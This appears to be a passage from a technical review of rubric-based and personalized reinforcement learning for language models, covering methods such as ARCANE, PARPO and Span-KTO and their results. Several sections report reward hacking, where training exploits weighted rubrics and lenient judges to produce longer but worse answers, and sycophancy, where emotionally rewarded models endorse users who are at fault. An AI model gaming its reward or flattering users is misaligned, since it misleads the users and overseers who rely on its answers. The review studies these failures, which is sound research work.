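Later work has changed rubrics during training and applied them to more kinds of task. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights the criteria in response to the policy's errors. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, use experts' criteria to give agents more frequent rewards. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which combining rubric rewards with verifiable rewards did better than using either alone.

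### Training a model to write the rubric

Fixed rubrics leave open how to find out what a particular client wants. *ARCANE*, released in December 2025, trains a manager model to ask. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The manager reads the task and asks the stakeholder a few questions.
2. It uses the answers to write a rubric. Each criterion has a weight and a check, which is either a short program or an instruction to a language-model judge.
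3. A worker model receives the rubric in its prompt and does the task.
4. The stakeholder's true utility function scores the result, and the manager's reward is this score minus the costs of asking questions and running checks.

In symbols, the reward is

$$r=U^*(y)-\lambda_q C_q-\lambda_c C_c,$$

where $U^*$ is the true utility, $C_q$ and $C_c$ are the costs of questions and checks, and $\lambda_q$ and $\lambda_c$ set their prices. The cost of checks grows with the time and money they take. The cost of questions depends on how many easy, medium and hard ones the manager asks:

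$$C_q=\frac{\ln(1+0.1\,n_{\text{easy}}+0.5\,n_{\text{medium}}+n_{\text{hard}})}{\ln 16}.$$

Ten easy questions carry a total penalty of 0.25, the same as one hard question. Because of the logarithm, each extra question of the same difficulty adds less to the penalty than the one before.

The manager first learns from synthetic conversations through supervised training. It then trains with reinforcement learning, using group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO. For each task, the manager samples four rubrics, the worker produces an output for each, and the optimizer compares the four rewards as GRPO would. GSPO uses a single probability ratio for the whole rubric, $s=\rho^{1/n}$, instead of GRPO's separate ratio for each token. Here $\rho$ is the factor by which the rubric's probability has changed since sampling, and $n$ is its length in tokens.

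*ARCANE* trains only the manager, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to write better instructions for a worker that stays unchanged. PPP, by contrast, trained the agent that did the work. Training only the manager suits developers who can reach a worker only through a company's interface, but any improvement is not evidence that the worker itself has become better at adapting to people.

The published pseudocode has a flaw in how it penalizes questions. It runs one conversation per task and samples all four rubrics from it, so all four get the same penalty, which cancels out when the optimizer subtracts the group's mean. Training would then not push the manager to ask fewer or easier questions. But the paper reports a steady trade-off between utility and burden as the penalties change, so the actual code may run a separate conversation for each rubric.

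### Results on 44 tasks

The experiments use GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks that produce files such as spreadsheets, reports and charts. Experts wrote a "gold" rubric for each of 219 tasks, 175 for training and 44 for testing. For a healthcare company's financial report, for example, the gold rubric gives 10 points for a valid Word file, 20 for revenue totals that match the source and 10 for a professional tone. Programs check about a quarter of all criteria and a language model judges the rest.

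The table gives the average true utility when the worker makes one attempt and when the system picks the best of eight.

| Rubric that guides the worker | One attempt | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Manager after supervised training | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Manager after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Gold rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The manager trained by reinforcement learning closes a third of the gap between no rubric and the gold rubric with one attempt, and about 70% with eight. A learned rubric therefore seems to help more in choosing among finished outputs than in guiding the worker toward a good one.

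The comparison at eight attempts may be unfair, though. The main text describes the manager choosing an output with its own rubric, but the appendix defines the main metric as the highest true utility among the attempts. If the rows with learned rubrics use that definition, they benefit from a choice the manager couldn't have made, because it has no access to the true utility. The appendix also lists GPT-5 as the worker, while the discussion of limitations describes the worker without a rubric as Qwen-3. If the workers differed, the first row differs from the others in more than the rubric.

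The reported gain from reinforcement learning is also inconsistent. The paper gives an average improvement of 0.044 per task over supervised training, but the two means it reports, 0.7460 and 0.6817, differ by 0.064. The two values for the gain should be equal over the same 44 tasks. Reinforcement learning did better on 22 tasks and worse on 19, so the average depends on its wins being larger than its losses. A test that ranks the differences by size gives a one-sided p-value of 0.018.

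The paper also tests whether a learned rubric ranks eight outputs in the same order as the gold rubric. Its measure is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). If $u_i$ is the true utility of the output in position $i$, and $u_i^*$ is the true utility in that position under the ideal order, then

$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}u_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{8}u_i^*/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

The score was 0.800 for an untrained manager that asked no questions, 0.810 after supervised training and 0.872 after reinforcement learning. A perfect ranking scores 1, but the worst possible ranking still scores above 0. For example, if three outputs are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, ranking them in reverse order scores 0.79. The improvement in scores is therefore easier to interpret than the scores themselves. No manager always ranked the right three outputs highest.

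Reinforcement learning improved the ranking score by 12.5% on legal and compliance tasks and 11.5% on content and communication tasks. The score rose just 1.9% on data analysis and fell 8.1% on operational tasks. The paper suggests that learned rubrics help most where quality is subjective and has many parts. With only 44 tasks across these groups, a few unusual ones could produce much of this pattern.

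None of these experiments shows how much the questions contribute, because the manager that has no conversation is also untrained. Adding a manager trained by reinforcement learning to write rubrics without asking questions would separate the two effects. The experiments also don't test what happens when a client's weights change after the manager has written the rubric, which is when explicit weights should be most useful.

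### High scores for worse work

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones, as in the answer with the wrong dose of bicarbonate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that training exploits this. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics and then scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria, called coverage and appropriateness. The coverage criteria are detailed, specific to each case, and similar to those used in training. The appropriateness criteria are held-out criteria from physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

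| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model trained on the weighted sum replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

ProRubric, the method in the last row, sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. If $q_i$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, a group's score is the product of its $q_i$, and its weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. In the bicarbonate example, one group could contain the formula, the safe dose and the reason for starting with a partial correction. The answer would then lose all 2.7 points in the group for missing the dose, and its score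 would drop from 0.81 to 0.49.

A group also earns no credit if the answer triggers its failure clause, for example by delaying urgent care. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. Even with the full method, appropriateness remained well below its level before training, perhaps because high scores on easy groups can offset a failed one.

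Better grouping can't help with qualities that the rubric never mentions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong judge. When three frontier models had the rubric, they preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. A client who values brevity would need a brevity criterion with enough weight to offset all the criteria that reward adding text.

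The worker in *ARCANE* has less opportunity to learn such tricks, because no update reinforces them. But it can read the rubric, and choosing the best of eight outputs favours the ones the judge overrates.

### Errors by the judge

Even a complete rubric depends on a judge that applies it correctly. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 individual criteria that people had labelled as met or unmet. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. The best score was 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on records of coding agents at work, which are about seven times as long. Human annotators scored about the same, at 94.5% and 90.5%.

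If a judge is right about each criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 12 criteria in a rubric right only 28% of the time. A weighted sum can tolerate scattered errors, since some raise the score and others lower it. Consistent errors are more harmful because the model can learn to exploit them during training. The judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) credited responses with 10.4% of the elements they lacked but rejected only 0.1% of those they contained. Five of the 130 lines in its checklists produced 25 of its 85 errors.

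Mahmoud and colleagues measured how a policy comes to exploit such errors. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to give full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, which is a reason to limit each criterion to one requirement.

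Adding more judges may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases that a different kind of model had confidently got wrong. They made the same error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121 or so.

### Wishes that resist itemizing

Some of what people want is hard to put into criteria. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, using 317 million human judgments of texts, such as votes, prizes and acceptances. They compared models that predict these judgments from written criteria with models that also learn from the texts. In peer review and creative writing, the written criteria did not account for 34% to 39% of the preference that the fuller models could predict. The gap reached 28% in software and 26% in mathematics, where a program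 can check correctness but people still prefer some solutions to others.

The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment, so one client's wishes might be easier to write down than a community's. But the study treats purely personal taste as noise, so it doesn't measure how much of that taste a rubric would capture.

People may find it easier to compare two drafts than to score them. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 lawyers to evaluate answers to 30 legal tasks, which a model had written at three intended levels of quality. The ranking from the lawyers' comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended ranking, compared with 0.150 for the ranking from their rubric scores. The difference was smaller for single judgments, where comparisons favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%. The better answers also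 tended to be longer, and length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them.

A manager could therefore show a client two drafts instead of asking about abstract criteria, and write the rubric based on which draft the client prefers. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) similarly proposes criteria based on a user's history and keeps only those that hold consistently across it.

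The experiments in *ARCANE* can't show whether a manager can handle wishes that are hard to itemize, because gold rubrics replace the stakeholders. Every wish is already a weighted criterion, so the manager only has to recover an existing list. Real stakeholders may not know how much each criterion matters to them, may contradict themselves, or may recognize what they want only when they see it.

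The gold rubrics may not represent personal preferences either. When two annotators wrote rubrics for the same 20 tasks, they largely agreed on the criteria, and their weights differed by only 3.2 points on average. This agreement is a good sign for the rubrics' quality, but it suggests that they describe what most competent readers would want. A manager could learn that standard from the training tasks without getting better at finding out what one person wants. Giving each task two stakeholders with conflicting gold rubrics would test whether this had happened.

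## Learning from individual users and changing preferences

A rubric can describe what one client wants, but a model usually trains on feedback from many people. Some rate everything generously, and others rarely give high marks.

| Output | Score | Advantage, users pooled | Advantage, users separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user, better output | 0.9 | +1.15 | +1 |
| First user, worse output | 0.8 | +0.82 | −1 |
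| Second user, better output | 0.3 | −0.82 | +1 |
| Second user, worse output | 0.2 | −1.15 | −1 |

Normalizing all four scores together reinforces the first user's worse output and penalizes the second user's better one. Normalizing each user's scores separately corrects both errors.

If the model can tell the two users apart, pooling does less damage than the signs suggest. The model can't make all its possible outputs for one user more likely at once, so in the long run only the gap between the better and the worse output matters. Pooling shrinks that gap from 2 to 0.33, which leaves a signal about a sixth as strong.

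The problem arises only when a comparison group mixes responses for different users. Ordinary GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so including the user's profile in the prompt puts responses for different users in separate groups. Mixing can occur when several users ask the same question and the optimizer groups their responses together, or when it normalizes over a whole batch.

### Separate advantages for quality and preference

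Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, first work out what a model gains by treating users differently. Suppose it can plan a day in Tokyo around museums or around anime, and user $u$ prefers museums with probability $z_u$. A model that picks the best plan for each user, instead of one plan for everyone, raises the chance of offering the preferred plan by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|z_u-\tfrac12|\,\big]-\big|\,\mathbb{E}[z_u]-\tfrac12\,\big|.$$

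If half the users prefer museums with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.2, planning museum visits for everyone succeeds 55% of the time, while planning separately for each group succeeds 85% of the time. Separate plans give no improvement if both groups are more likely to prefer the same option.

Their training method, PARPO, gives each attempt one reward for general quality and another for how well it suits the user. The quality advantage $A^{\text{base}}$ uses GRPO's formula. For the preference advantage, PARPO keeps a running mean $m_u$ and variance $v_u$ of each user's past preference rewards, which together it calls the user's anchor. After each batch, it updates the mean with the batch average $\bar R_u$, and updates the variance in the same way:

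$$m_u\leftarrow\rho\,m_u+(1-\rho)\,\bar R_u.$$

If $R_i$ is the preference reward for attempt $i$ and $\bar R$ the mean for its group, then

$$A_i^{\text{pers}}=\frac{R_i-\max\big(\bar R,\;m_u-\gamma\sqrt{v_u}\big)}{\sqrt{v_u}},\qquad A_i=w_{\text{base}}A_i^{\text{base}}+w_{\text{pers}}A_i^{\text{pers}}.$$

In this example, the user's preference rewards usually have a standard deviation of 0.1, the baseline is the group mean, and both weights are 1.

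| Attempt | Quality | Preference | GRPO on the sum | PARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work that suits the user | 1 | 0.6 | +1.18 | +2 |
| Good work that doesn't | 1 | 0.4 | +0.78 | 0 |
| Poor work that suits the user | 0 | 0.6 | −0.78 | 0 |
| Poor work that doesn't | 0 | 0.4 | −1.18 | −2 |

GRPO mostly optimizes for quality, because the quality scores vary more than the preference scores. PARPO weights the two rewards equally, so good work that doesn't match the user's preference gets no more credit than poor work that does. Giving quality a higher weight would change that.

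The anchor matters when a whole group does badly. If a user's preference rewards average 0.7 and $\gamma=1$, the baseline can't fall below 0.6. In a group that scores 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, GRPO would reinforce the first attempt, while PARPO discourages all four. (The paper describes the rule as stopping the baseline from drifting too far above the user's usual level, but taking a maximum only stops it from falling too far below.)

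The paper also argues that standard GRPO's advantage estimates are structurally biased. The proof assumes that GRPO pools users, so it doesn't apply when each group serves a single user.

### What the PARPO ablations show

ETAPP is a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, such as scheduling and shopping, for 16 simulated people. A judge scores personalization, proactivity and procedure out of 5, and the overall score is their average divided by 5. The ablations use a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

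| Version | Personalization | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.23 | 0.771 |
| GRPO instead of PARPO | 3.93 | 0.723 |
| Separate rewards without the anchor | 3.90 | 0.725 |
| No preference reward | 3.75 | 0.721 |
| No quality reward | 3.77 | 0.720 |
| No learned preference model | 4.00 | 0.760 |
| Preference model without its "interest" part | 3.85 | 0.719 |
| No memory of reusable skills | 3.66 | 0.701 |

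Separating the rewards had almost no effect without the anchor, so the anchor seems to account for most of PARPO's advantage over GRPO. Plain GRPO scored 0.673 without the memory or the learned preference model, so about half of the full method's lead over it came from adding those two components rather than from PARPO.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile. The learned preference model helps calculate the preference reward, and one part of the model is meant to separate a user's own interests from what is merely popular. Removing that part did far more damage than removing the whole model. Removing the quality reward also hurt personalization about as much as removing the preference reward did. Variation between runs could explain both results, and could also account for some of the anchor's apparent benefit.

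SJAgent, built from merchant data on a large Chinese e-commerce platform, compares whole systems on the advice they give merchants. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the full method earned a reward of 0.811, compared with 0.763 for the next-best trained system and 0.659 for GRPO. But on matching the merchant's profile, the closest measure to preference adaptation, it scored 2.896, nearly the same as the best rival trained at that size (2.894) and well below GPT-4o (3.886). Its lead in reward came from other qualities, such as using authentic data.

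Zhang, Li and colleagues also asked 15 experts to compare responses to 20 ETAPP tasks without knowing which system wrote each response. The experts preferred PARPO's responses on average, with the largest margin for relevance to the user. This result supports the complete system but doesn't show how much the optimizer contributed.

### Sharing a scale among similar users

Preference-batched GRPO pools only part of the calculation. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PB-GRPO*, subtract the mean $\bar r_q$ of each prompt's own group, as GRPO does, but divide by a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ estimated from all the users in a bucket with similar preferences:

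$$A_{q,i}=\frac{r_{q,i}-\bar r_q}{\sigma_k}.$$

Suppose one user's attempts score 0.71 and 0.69, and a similar user's score 0.9 and 0.5. GRPO gives both pairs advantages of +1 and −1, so a trivial difference counts as much as a large one. Scaling both pairs by the standard deviation of all four scores instead gives the first pair ±0.07 and the second ±1.41. The small penalties in the PPP reward have the same problem under GRPO.

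A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained in conversations with 128 simulated people, whose hidden preferences were of 32 kinds. One of these people is a design student who is tired of being compared with a successful cousin and wants someone to listen without giving advice. With 100 new simulated people, the trained model satisfied the hidden preference in 63.8% of conversations, compared with 54.6% for GRPO and 38.5% for REINFORCE++, which normalizes over the whole batch.

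The ranking fits the argument against pooling, but it comes from one training run per method, and Claude Sonnet 4 both simulated the users and judged the results. A scale estimated from more scores also varies less, whether or not the users are alike. Putting users into buckets at random would show whether similar preferences matter.

### Rewarding turns, conversations and what follows

These methods still need a score that reflects what the user thinks of the agent's work. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, tested several ways of calculating one in eight environments with simulated users, including a travel service and guessing games. Each turn $t$ can earn a reward $r_t$. The score for an attempt is either the sum of these rewards or a discounted sum that favours early progress:

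$$r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2r_3+\dots$$

They combined these scores with different ways of crediting individual turns. The table shows the average results.

| Credit for turns | Score for the attempt | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Discounted | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Rescaled reward of each turn | Discounted | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Includes later rewards | Discounted | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Equal | Sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

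Changing how the whole attempt was scored mattered more than scoring individual turns differently. In a guessing game, a good question narrows the possibilities but earns no reward by itself, so a turn's own reward is a poor guide to its value. Step-level rewards helped more in ViStep-RL, where a program could verify each subgoal.

The trained 4-billion-parameter model improved much less in environments it hadn't trained on. Its travel score rose from 0.14 to 0.51, but its score on unfamiliar search tasks rose only from 0.856 to 0.864. A supervised stage before reinforcement learning also contributed to these gains.

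In two of the games, the models did better with real people than with GPT-4o as the user, because people volunteered useful hints. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite in customer service. People may be more cooperative in a game than when they have a problem with an order.

*CollabLLM* takes the later conversation into account when it rewards a response. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, sample several ways in which a simulated user might continue the conversation after response $m_j$, and average the reward for the complete conversation:

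$$\text{MR}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R(\text{history},m_j,\text{future})\big].$$

The conversation's reward $R$ combines task success, a penalty for the amount of text, and a judge's rating of how interactive the model was. The model can therefore earn reward for asking a clarifying question that leads to a better answer.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several algorithms. With online DPO, it solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model when prompted to ask questions. Its interactivity score in document editing rose from 62 to 92, but the reward included a rating of interactivity. An ablation on document editing gives better evidence that looking ahead helps, because a reward that used a simulated future did better than one with the same components but no simulated future.

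In a study with 201 people, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The reward doesn't distinguish between users who want different things from the same task, so these gains show better collaboration in general.

### Learning from real conversations

Developers can also learn from what users say about the work. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at its company used a coding assistant. A language model checked each user reply for signs of approval or rejection. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive, because satisfied users usually just moved on to the next request.

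The team's method, Span-KTO, trains on these recorded sessions and doesn't sample new attempts, so it isn't reinforcement learning in the sense of GRPO. A span $S$ is everything the assistant did in response to one request $x$. Its implicit reward is

$$r(S)=\log\pi_\theta(S\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(S\mid x).$$

Training raises this number for spans users approved of and lowers it for spans they rejected. The model learns to reproduce neutral spans, as in supervised fine-tuning.

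| Benchmark | Supervised on all spans | Span-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Aone-bench (internal) | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| OctoBench (following instructions for coding agents) | 62.3% | 67.4% |

The rejected work was still useful for training. Supervised training that ignored it lowered the average score on three SWE-bench tests from 41.8% to 37.2%, while giving it slightly less weight raised the score to 44.4%. On tasks it failed to solve, the Span-KTO model also communicated better and wasted less effort than the supervised model, according to a model judge.

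Simulated users can't provide this signal, because it comes from people with real work to finish. However, Span-KTO trains one model on all the engineers' reactions, and the benchmarks use the same checks for every user. The results therefore show that real feedback can improve coding, but they don't show whether it helps a model adapt to a particular engineer.

### When users want to hear that they are right

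Rewarding a model for users' reactions is risky if some users want flattery. *RLVER* (2025) trains a model in conversations with simulated users and rewards it based on their emotional state at the end. The training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on an emotional-support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2.

*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan et al., 2026) tested the trained models on simulated users who manipulate, escalate or demand unconditional validation. The best one scored 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. A separate score for tracking the user's emotional state barely differed between trained and untrained models ($p=0.650$). Training had made the model better at improving the user's mood but not measurably better at tracking it. With 480 conversations across eight conditions, the test could have missed a small gain. S K and colleagues also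 caution that the tracking score reflects what is visible in the dialogue, not what the model understands internally.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of training with simulated users who want validation. In RLVER, 24.6% of the simulated users secretly hope the model will say they aren't to blame. The team varied this share from 0% to 50%, kept the rest of the training fixed, and tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. The community had judged the writer to be at fault in half of the posts.

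The original model told 34% of the at-fault writers that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate about the same, and each 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points.

Two measures from signal-detection theory show what changed. Let $H$ be the share of blameless writers whom the model endorses, $F$ the share of at-fault writers whom it endorses, and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

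$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}.$$

The measure $d'$ shows how well the model separates the two kinds of writer, and a lower $c$ means that it endorses people more readily. For the original model, $H=0.61$ and $F=0.34$, so $d'$ is about 0.69 and $c$ about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% slightly increased $d'$ and lowered $c$ by 0.46, so the model still separated the two groups but endorsed both more readily. Starting from the original model, that drop in $c$ alone would raise endorsement from 61% to 77% for blameless writers and from 34% to 52% for those at fault.

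Asking the model for honesty did not measurably reduce the rise in its endorsement of writers who were at fault. Endorsement rose by 11 points when these writers asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request.

Each comparison group already served one simulated user, so normalizing separately for each user wouldn't have solved this. The model had no information about which users wanted validation, so it learned one standard that worked on average. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model endorsed at least 96% of users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. Giving a model more information about individual users can therefore make its flattery more selective without making its answers more honest.

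One suggested safeguard is to check the mix of users before training and add some who reward disagreement. Penalties on endorsement gave different results from run to run. The Qwen Team's labels offer another possible safeguard, because they record whether the user complained separately from whether the complaint was fair. A developer could use them to avoid training a coding assistant to give in to engineers who reject correct work.

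Flattery may not even please the user. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) includes a conversation, chosen to illustrate a rival method, in which an RLVER model endorsed a user's hostile view of a conflict and the user's emotion score then fell to 10 out of 100. Rewarding empathy can have other drawbacks. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), GRPO with a judge's empathy scores weakened a model's factual recall and its honesty about beliefs.

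### When priorities change during a task

A client may want speed at the start of a project and quality later. Suppose an agent can work either quickly or carefully.

| Way of working | Speed | Quality | Value with 70% weight on speed | Value with 70% weight on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Careful | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

If each set of weights applies for half the project, a model trained on the average weights works fast throughout and earns 0.70, while one that switches at the right moment earns 0.765.

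Changing weights also complicate rewards for progress. Let $s_t$ be the list of scores after step $t$ and $w_t$ the weights at that time. The change in value is

$$w_t\cdot s_t-w_{t-1}\cdot s_{t-1}=w_t\cdot(s_t-s_{t-1})+(w_t-w_{t-1})\cdot s_{t-1}.$$

The first term on the right comes from the agent's work and the second from the client's change of mind. In the earlier legal workflow example, where alignment rose from 0.61 to 0.71 although the manager did nothing, the second term accounts for the whole rise. Comparing attempts within a group doesn't remove this unearned reward, because the attempts have different scores when the client's preferences change. Training on the first term alone would remove it, but the agent would then get no reward for anticipating the change.

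ARCANE's adjustable weights can reorder finished work, but the agent also has to act differently in its next step. One way to do this is to give the policy the current weights as input and vary them during training, so that it learns a range of behaviours instead of one compromise. Su and colleagues did something similar by putting each user's preferences in the prompt. Wang, Yin and colleagues cite D3PO, a more general method for conditioning on preferences. The policy still needs the right weights, so the agent must notice when the client's priorities change or ask about them.

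Another approach is to keep learning and let old evidence fade, as PARPO's anchor does. The anchor absorbs half of a lasting change in about seven updates with $\rho=0.9$ and about 69 with $\rho=0.99$, but the slower average is steadier. If the batch averages vary independently, its standard deviation is 7% of theirs, compared with 23% for the faster one.

If a user's scores drop because their preferences have changed, the old baseline may discourage every attempt, including those that best suit the new preferences, until the anchor catches up. The anchor also affects only training updates, so it can't help an agent that learns of a change halfway through a task.

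Memory can adapt sooner to changing preferences. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe an existing method, Preference-Aware Memory Update, that revises an agent's long-term memory, rather than just adding to it, as a user's tendencies change.

Such records can also expose private information. An anchor holds only a few numbers per user, but the skill memory used with PARPO stores what worked for each person. When it retrieves a skill, it also considers other skills from the same user. One user's habits could therefore end up in another user's prompt unless the developer limits what can be searched.

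### Testing adaptation in long tasks

The training methods above have mostly been applied to shorter tasks or stable goals. PB-GRPO's simulated people keep the same preference for at most eight rounds, and PARPO's formulation fixes the user's profile at the start. *CollabLLM* measures success against a goal set in advance. UserRL allows 16 turns, but even its best model earned its last reward after only 6.6 turns on average. Span-KTO uses training data from real sessions in which engineers could correct or extend their requests, but its coding benchmarks have fixed tasks.

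*EIBench* (2026) uses a simulated user whose anger and trust change after every reply. This tests whether a model can respond to a changing mood, but not necessarily to changing preferences, because someone can become angrier and still want the same thing.

Manager Agent Gym would be a better test, because its stakeholders can change their priorities during long projects. A developer could train a manager there with the current weights on the stakeholder's priorities as an input. One copy would receive the new weights as soon as they changed, and another would have to infer them from the stakeholder's messages. If the first copy did much better, the main difficulty would be noticing the change. If both did badly, the main difficulty would be acting on the change.
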